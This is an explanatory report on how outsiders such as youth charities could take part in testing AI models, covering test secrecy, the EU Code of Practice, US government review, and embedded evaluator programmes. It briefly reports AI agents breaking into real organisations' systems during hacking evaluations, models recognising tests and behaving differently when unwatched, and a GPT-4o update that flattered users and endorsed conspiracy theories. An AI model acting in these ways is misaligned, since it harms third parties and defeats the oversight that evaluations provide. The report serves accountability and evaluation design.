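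A test can also do damage even if nothing is stolen. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The victims had no part in the tests. Anyone who runs such a test must be able to contain it, and most charities could not. But a charity that grades written replies isn't running anything that could escape. According to NPR, both companies said after the incidents that they were expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

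### Hazardous knowledge

The answers to a biology test could still help an attacker in 20 years, and so could a transcript in which the model corrects a failed experiment. A software flaw is dangerous until users have installed a fix, and a way around a chatbot's safeguards is dangerous until the developer blocks it.

Results are usually less hazardous than the material behind them. If a developer announced that its model had answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, an attacker would learn little beyond which chatbot to try. He could learn much more from one of the correct answers. The risk of helping attackers can therefore justify hiding transcripts, but it is a poor reason to hide scores, the number of testers or the time they had. Similarly, the Code lets developers cut details from a public summary if these would weaken their safeguards, but still requires them to describe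 the results in general terms.

Lay people can't write or grade technical questions about weapons because the knowledge involved is hazardous, but they can still say which losses matter most. The self-harm test is less hazardous. Some replies may describe methods, and evaluators shouldn't publish those, but helpline staff already handle such material carefully in their work.

### Questions that a model has already seen

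Evaluators need to keep test questions confidential mainly so that the questions don't end up in the developer's training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 60% of them without having seen them before. If 50 of the questions were in its training data and it memorised the answers, it will get those 50 right and about 90 of the other 150, for a score of 70%. Safety tests can mislead in the same way. A model might reply perfectly to a teenager's message that was in its training data, but badly to the same message in other words.

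OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, in February 2026. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and concluded that the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Keeping the problems secret might have kept them out of training data, but it could also have stopped outsiders from finding the faulty checks.

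Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect text from the web in bulk. Samwald and colleagues mention respect for "canary strings" as one sign of a sound evaluation. These are distinctive pieces of text that authors put into test files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. Signatories also agree not to train on external evaluators' inputs to a released model, or on its replies, without the evaluators' permission. A charity that tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has to rely on the terms of service instead.

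Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Publishing a test's questions could make it easier to recognise, although a model may also detect that an unfamiliar scenario is artificial.

These are reasons not to publish a complete test, but affected people can still write one, because whoever writes a test has to know the questions anyway. A charity that kept its questions private until the test began would probably protect them better than a public website could, but fewer developers would use them. The DisaBench team has instead made its prompts openly available, so developers will be able to train on them as well as run them.

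### Classified information

Governments classify information that could damage national security, such as weapon designs or intelligence about hostile groups. It can stay secret for decades, and neither a charity nor a developer can waive the rules. Classification is the firmest barrier to participation, but it covers only a small part of testing. According to TecnoAndroid, the classified parts of the US federal process include benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier", meaning the most advanced. Even for weapons, the Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use substitutes for the secret material.

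### Participants' privacy and safety

Participants may also want to keep personal information from the developer. A teenager who describes her self-harm in a workshop may not want her school, a future employer or an AI company to know about it. A woman who has left a violent partner could be in danger if a report reveals which town she lives in. Removing names isn't always enough. If a system card thanks six young people from one clinic, their classmates may work out who they are.

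Privacy limits what a developer may keep and publish, but it is seldom a reason to exclude anyone. Evaluators can usually use what someone tells them without identifying that person. For example, a teenager's remark that she only ever asked the chatbot about hiding things from her mother can become a test message without her name, age or school. Under the Code, external evaluators who come across sensitive data about a released model's users should collect only what they need, pass none of it on and delete it as soon as the law allows. The Code doesn't set matching terms for people who help design or run tests. Data protection law still applies to them, but the charity would be wise to agree on terms before anyone tells their story.

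Anonymity also makes the participants' influence harder to trace, because nobody can ask them whether their advice changed the test. The charity could confirm on their behalf whether it did.

### The Code's conditions for evaluators

The Code turns some of these concerns into conditions for the external evaluators who test a model before its release. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Most charities would meet this condition, except perhaps those that rely heavily on the developer's donations.

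Appendix 3.4 deals with expertise. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the appendix lists qualifications that indicate one or the other:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a closely related one

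A small charity could meet the last of these. Someone who has worked on a self-harm helpline for three years has directly relevant experience if the developer has accepted harm to young people's mental health as a systemic risk. For harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, three years of helping fraud victims might count. Neither kind of work would count for biological weapons. Most of the young people the charity's staff speak for would not qualify under any heading, because having self-harmed isn't work experience.

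Appendix 3.5 is harder to satisfy. An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models, which few small charities have done. It also needs suitable information security, both internally and in its dealings with others. A helpline that protects its callers' records already has some of this security, but protecting an unreleased model from professional thieves may take equipment and advice that it can't afford. The requirement to protect commercially confidential information is easier to meet, because it applies only to evaluators who need such information, and a charity can meet it by signing an agreement.

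A small charity on its own would usually fail to meet the requirements of Appendix 3.5, mainly because it lacks technical experience. It could still contribute its knowledge of the risk to a team whose other members run the tests. Samwald and colleagues provide for the AI Office to help small developers arrange external evaluations, but include no equivalent help for small evaluators.

The background checks in Appendix 4.4 cover employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control access to them. Evaluators do not get this access by exchanging messages with a model. Even where the checks apply, a developer can replace them with another measure that achieves the same protection, and many youth charities already vet their staff. If a developer extended the checks to everyone who took part, people with criminal records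 or an uncertain immigration status might stay away, and they may know most about how a model treats prisoners or migrants.

All these conditions apply only to people who carry out evaluations, not to people the developer interviews about a risk. The charity can't use them to demand a place as an evaluator. If a developer searches properly, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified external evaluator, it may rely on its own tests rather than invite a less qualified organisation, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

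### The right to publish after release

Evaluators get clearer rights once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the released model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories don't have to give this access for a model that counts as no riskier than one already assessed. Each signatory publishes criteria for choosing evaluators and can set stricter ones for the more dangerous kinds of access. A charity might therefore qualify to test the ordinary version even if it couldn't keep the version with the fewest safeguards secure.

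The developer also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, whether legally, such as by suing them, or technically, such as by closing their accounts. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for reporting flaws. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The limit can be longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

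Six weeks is a reasonable delay before publishing a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, because the developer can use the time to block it. The same delay is much harder to justify if a charity finds that a chatbot discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Publishing that finding would not help an attacker, and parents could act on it the same day.

The protection applies only to evaluators covered by the measure, so a charity that tests a chatbot through an ordinary account can't be sure of having it. The protection is also limited because the developer is the first to judge whether a case is exceptional.

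No such time limit applies to evaluators who test a model before its release. Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes these evaluators' available reports in its own report to the AI Office, in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and a developer can write those obligations into the contract before the work begins. An evaluator who found something alarming might therefore be unable to disclose it publicly until the contract allowed it.

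An evaluator could still take what it learned to the authorities. The Code says one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against people who warn authorities about systemic risks, using information they learned while working for the developer and reasonably believe to be true. This is only an example of good practice, though EU whistleblower law applies separately.

### When secrecy protects the developer

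A failed safety test is also commercially sensitive, and a company would naturally prefer that nobody read about it. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports include and leave out. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall". Under its terms with evaluators in 2025, OpenAI had the final say over which parts of their reports went into its system cards. A developer with that power can remove a dangerous detail or an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which it removed.

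Some evaluators have obtained better terms and publish their reports in full on their own websites. Several also follow a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose the conditions of their work and any conflicts of interest. In one such disclosure, SecureBio reported that it had a short time with OpenAI's Astra. This reflected poorly on OpenAI but revealed no biological information.

Publication terms can matter more when evaluators have closer access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of its own employees. They should be able to see problems that evaluators with less access would miss. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found that the two firms didn't mention the potential conflict in their press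 releases.

Developers can also avoid unwelcome findings by choosing who gets access to their models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that organisations without a relationship with a developer are often denied full access to its models and training data. Hatheway wants universities and non-profits to have their own computing power and funding so they can check companies' safety claims and publish the results.

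### Secret testing by the US government

Governments can hide their own conduct in the same way. The US Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has stopped publishing its findings, according to the Associated Press' *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Another possible explanation is limited capacity, since the centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

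In a separate part of the federal process, the White House said in early August 2026 it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. It didn't publish the text, name the companies taking part or explain the legal basis. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested these details under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, and three other federal bodies.

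The organisation argues that officials can now influence which companies release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). TecnoAndroid also objects that when a model causes damage, as in the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders can't find out whether the government's review was unfinished, out of date or skipped.

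The government refused to hand over key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter of refusal, which Protect Democracy has posted online. Officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. The records are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

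The letter claims several exemptions, including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential communications. The business exemption could plausibly cover the list of partners, because officials say they derived the list from companies' confidential customer lists. But the list would also show who outside the developers sees a model early, and whether any of them represents the public.

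The national security claim is harder to assess. In September, TecnoAndroid reported that parts of the process were classified but the framework was not. It also reported that a government spokesperson had said unclassified material need not go to everyone. The October letter nevertheless warns of "grave damage to national security" if the withheld material gets out. Officials may have classified the framework since then, or the earlier reports may have been wrong. The text could also contain technical thresholds that would help a hostile state, but it is less obvious why the conditions for joining a voluntary scheme would need the same protection.

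Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The White House has since replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

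## How could outsiders take part without seeing what must stay secret?

A youth charity can help test an unreleased model without logging into it, because it can contribute most of its knowledge when the test is written, before the model arrives. It could also study an older model, ask for results without the underlying material, or sign a confidentiality agreement that covers only the sensitive parts. The table compares five arrangements.

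| Arrangement | What participants see | What they decide | Who runs the test | What the public gets | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups write a test for an approved evaluator | Their own test, the scores, perhaps some replies | What counts as harm and how to score it | An external evaluator | Scores, scoring guide and a few sample questions | Tried in parts |
| Groups test the model's released predecessor | What any user sees | What to test and what to publish | The groups | Whatever the groups publish | Tried often, but developers rarely report using the findings |
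| A standing panel works under confidentiality | Test plans and results | Its advice, or its vote if the rules give it one | The developer or an external evaluator | The panel's opinion, with redactions | Established in medicine and biology, but unproven for AI releases |
| Outsiders send questions through a secure system | Only the answers | Which questions to ask | The system, using the developer's data | Questions and answers | Pilots only |
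| A public panel advises on acceptance criteria | A briefing on risks and safeguards | Which limits to recommend | Nobody, since the panel meets before the tests | The advice and the developer's written answer | A proposal |

There is no known case in which any of these arrangements changed a decision to release a general-purpose AI model.

### Groups write the test and an evaluator runs it

The young people and the charity write the scenarios and the scoring guide, and an external evaluator runs them on the new model. The evaluator already has secure access, so the developer doesn't have to trust anyone new.

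HealthBench and DisaBench each tried part of this arrangement. But physicians rather than patients wrote HealthBench's criteria, and OpenAI ran the benchmark on Astra without an independent evaluator. DisaBench tested only released models.

The main weakness is that scorers can misread a guide when the people who wrote it aren't there to explain it, as happened with the embroidered sarees. One or two of the charity's staff should therefore see the replies that scorers disagree on, under an agreement that keeps those replies confidential but lets the staff discuss the scenarios with young people. The developer could still ignore a bad score, but that would be harder if it had written down beforehand which score would delay the release.

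### A timetable for the self-harm test

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is too short to write a sound test with teenagers, so in this hypothetical timetable the test is written beforehand and the 20 days are used only to run and score it.

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| 9 to 8 months before the model arrives | The charity and evaluator agree on the harm, payment and publication terms, and seek ethical approval |
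| 7 to 6 months before | The charity recruits young people, obtains consent and holds workshops |
| 5 to 4 months before | The group writes 300 scenarios and a scoring guide with borderline examples |
| 3 to 2 months before | The evaluator tries the test on a released model and trains scorers, and a second group of young people checks the results |
| Last month before | The evaluator stores a dated copy of the test, and the developer records which score would delay the release |
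| Days 1–2 | The evaluator connects to the new model and holds trial conversations |
| Days 3–5 | The evaluator runs each scenario five times, making 1,500 conversations, and a program scores them all |
| Days 6–12 | People score a sample of 400 conversations |
| Days 13–14 | The charity's staff review disputed replies |
| Days 15–17 | The evaluator analyses the results and writes a report |
| Days 18–20 | The developer checks the report for errors and dangerous details, and the evaluator sends the final version to whoever decides on the release |

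Human scoring takes the largest share of the 20 days. If two people score each of the 400 conversations, spending 10 minutes each, the work takes about 133 hours. Because the material is distressing, five hours a day is probably enough for each scorer. At that pace, four scorers would finish in seven days.

Suppose this test had only four business days, as SecureBio did with Astra. If running the test took one day and writing the report took another, the same scorers could read 120 conversations in the remaining two days. At a failure rate of 12%, the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to nearly 6, if each conversation counts as separate evidence. The program could still score all 1,500 conversations, but nobody would have time to check its scores properly.

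The 20 days include no time for repairs. If the model fails, the developer has to fix it and the evaluator has to retest it, so a developer that hands over the model exactly 20 business days before launch has in effect already decided to release it.

### Testing the model that is already out

People outside the company can test a released model without access to secret information. The DEF CON and Singapore exercises worked this way, and ordinary users also test models every day without meaning to.

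In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) to argue for a formal reporting system. Anyone affected by a model could report a bad experience, an administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. They base the proposal partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, and say that public systems of this kind are not in mainstream use for AI.

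Complaints on social media worked for GPT-4o partly because the fault affected almost everyone and was entertaining to post about. A fault that affects only deaf teenagers may never get the same attention. A charity could collect reports of such a fault itself, since Dai and colleagues allow an outside organisation to act as administrator.

Reports are better for finding a problem than for measuring it. Suppose the charity receives 15 reports of a chatbot discouraging teenagers from talking to their parents one month, and 90 the next. The chatbot may have become worse, or a television programme may have told people where to complain. The charity can find out which by turning the reports into a test and running it on the chatbot versions from both months.

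A finding about an old model may not apply to a new one, and the developer may conclude that it has since fixed the problem. The charity should therefore give the developer or an evaluator the test along with the complaint. Running the same test on the next model would show whether it has the same fault, and a public report on the old model would make it awkward for the developer to skip the test.

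### A standing panel under confidentiality

A panel that already has its contracts, training and security arrangements could start work at short notice. Regulators of medicines and biological research have long given patients and local residents seats on such panels.

The European Medicines Agency's committee on drug safety includes a representative of patients' organisations. The European Commission appoints this person, so the company whose drug is under review has no say in the choice. Members declare their financial interests and keep companies' secrets. The committee can also hold public hearings. The first, in 2017, was on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can seriously harm a baby if the mother takes it during pregnancy. The patients who spoke didn't need to see confidential trial data to explain that warnings had not reached them. The next year the committee recommended tighter restrictions,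 including a warning on the box.

The US National Institutes of Health requires each institution whose genetic engineering research it supports to have a biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not review projects in which they have a direct financial interest. The committee can refuse to approve an experiment, which is far more power than any AI developer has given a charity. But the institution chooses the community members, so a cautious administrator can easily pick agreeable ones.

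An AI panel could combine the better parts of both models. An outside body would appoint the members, who would see test plans and scores but only a summary of anything hazardous. The group that the International Association for Suicide Prevention convened for Anthropic has the right kind of members, though its task was to advise on Claude's behaviour. The confidentiality agreement should let members say which harms the developer tested for and which it left out, so that they can still consult the people they represent, even if they can't discuss the results until the launch.

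A developer that creates its own panel can also dissolve it after an unwelcome opinion, whereas public rules require the medical and biological committees to exist.

### Questions in, answers out

A secure query system lets outsiders learn from the developer's data without seeing it. A researcher writes a question as a small computer program, the data's owner checks it, and the system runs it and returns only the answer. The charity might ask for the percentage of long test conversations in which the model suggested talking to another person. It would not need to read the conversations or access the model.

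OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software that lets outsiders study a system without seeing confidential information. In a pilot with the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist and violent extremist content online, outside researchers studied recommendation algorithms at Dailymotion and LinkedIn without receiving the underlying user data. OpenMined has also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on tests in which the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the questions. The pilots suggest that the technique works, but neither was part of a decision to release a commercial model.

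Answers can still reveal secrets. If the system reports seven harmful replies to users under 16, but six when the researcher leaves out one small town, the researcher has learned that a child in that town received a harmful reply. The system can refuse questions about very small groups or add random noise to the answers. Both remedies make the system less useful for studying small minorities, who may have the most reason to use it.

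A percentage also can't reveal a harm nobody thought to ask about. Young people who read 50 conversations might notice that the chatbot always apologises before mentioning a helpline, as if the suggestion were insulting. They probably wouldn't find this through queries, so the system is better for checking known concerns than for finding new ones.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has clearer rules on who may request data. A national regulator, rather than the platform, decides which researchers qualify for non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers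 and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, notes that the EU treats such access as sometimes indispensable to holding platforms accountable.

Most youth charities would need to partner with a university to qualify. The right also covers only designated services, including ChatGPT from January 2027, and does not extend to unreleased models.

### A public panel and a written answer

A panel on acceptance criteria needs no secret material. For example, if a rule required a model to point users to human help in 98% of the conversations that call for it, the panel could ask who the other 2% are likely to be. It might then recommend raising the threshold to 99.5% or setting a separate one for users under 16.

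The developer would have to respond in writing before testing began, by accepting the limit, rejecting it with reasons or proposing another. The timing matters because a developer that already knows its model scored 98.3% will find it easy to believe that 98% is enough. A written answer, even a rejection, would also create a traceable record, which platform consultations usually lack.

No developer is known to have done this for a release. Meta does something similar for content moderation. It funds an Oversight Board to review its decisions and responds publicly to the board's recommendations within 60 days. A duty to answer lets outsiders count the refusals and judge the reasons given, but it gives a panel no power over the decision, and a company's answers can become routine polite refusals.

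### The September 2026 promises

Developers have recently promised far more access to a different kind of outsider. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for testing early whether a model escapes its controls. Early testing matters less for the self-harm test, since the nearly finished model is the one teenagers will use.

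Six days after the promises, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. A developer shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on what they find.
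- Each developer should embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and "deep relevant technical expertise".
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited process for redacting narrow kinds of sensitive information.
- Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should survive an unflattering report.
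- Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

### What the companies have delivered

Publication soon became the main dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

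Anthropic then came fairly close to meeting the letter's conditions with one evaluator, METR. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

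Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve publication by new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. A charity would be a new evaluator, so it would probably start with the least freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Its staff were to have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the board committee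 that oversees safety. The committee gets the complete findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

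The pilots still give outsiders more access than they had before. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. But Altman promised employee-like access, and judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't provided it.

### What makes access useful

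Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that the results of such access are useful. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, faced this difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Researchers who didn't know what to look for might have left after two days believing they had seen everything.

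Even complete access helps little if the evaluator asks the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An embedded evaluator could read every record of a developer's mental health tests and confirm that the scores are correct, but if all the tests are short conversations, the evaluator still won't have examined the young people's main worry.

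Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, and warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Testing specific claims would suit a charity well. For example, young people can help define the claim "Our model encourages lonely teenagers to seek human support", and an evaluator can try to disprove it.

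### Where civil society could fit

No organisation that speaks for an affected group has a named role in either company's programme. The letter calls for differing viewpoints, but its demand for deep technical expertise would exclude most charities. People from the Algorithmic Justice League, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology signed the letter, all in a personal capacity.

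*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). A helpline worker has little to add on most of these subjects.

A charity could still give questions to an evaluator embedded at the developer. It could ask whether any test lasted longer than a day of simulated time, whether anyone who had self-harmed reviewed the scenarios, and how often the developer overruled clinicians. The evaluator could answer these questions without exposing a trade secret. Transluce would be a natural first partner, because it lists child safety and manipulation among its subjects and its OpenAI pilot examines the scope and quality of existing tests. The AI Evaluator Forum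 also cites a mental health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

Vouchers for participants are only part of the cost of writing a test. If 30 young people each attended three workshops at £50 a session, their vouchers would cost £4,500. Two half-time charity workers, paid pro rata on salaries of £40,000, would cost about £33,000 over ten months, and scorers paid £25 an hour would cost another £3,300. If the developer paid only the participants, the charity would have to cover most of the total.

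If the developer pays the full cost, the charity may hesitate to criticise a company that funds its staff. Specialist evaluators have the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many are small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. Discord's pilot has a similar split.

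In the long term, a common fund would be better. Developers would pay in according to their size, and a body they don't control would choose the projects. A charity could then publish a bad result without losing next year's money. The charity would still have to disclose other ties, such as donations from a developer or a trustee who works for one.

The current programmes don't set a high standard of independence. Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may be excellent and make the models safer, but it is weak evidence of independent scrutiny.

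### Legal protection

People who test a released model through ordinary accounts can break its terms of use by doing the job properly. A charity worker who sends a chatbot 300 messages about self-harm may look like someone the company should block. In 2024 more than 200 researchers complained that fear of account bans and legal action was discouraging independent tests, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They asked for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies won't punish testing done in good faith. Speakers at a workshop later that year supported the idea, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

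The Code now gives some evaluators of released models this protection. A charity the Code doesn't cover should get written permission that names the accounts it will use and protects it from both bans and lawsuits. If the charity evaluates an unreleased model, its contract should also say when it may publish and whom it may warn if it finds an immediate danger.

Employees need protection too, because outsiders depend on them to explain what the documents leave out. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

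### The same few organisations

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and evaluators with its experience are scarce. The companies have discussed barring staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

Charities could be overloaded even faster. If ten developers each released three models a year and asked the same youth charity for two workshops per model, the charity would have to hold 60 workshops a year. The teenagers would describe the worst period of their lives to one company after another, and the charity would have little time left for its helpline.

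A shared test would avoid most of this. The charity would write it once and update it every year, and evaluators could run it on all 30 models. But one group's blind spots would then affect every developer's results. Paying a second organisation to review the test and replacing some of the young people each year would reduce that risk, and would cost much less than starting again for every release.
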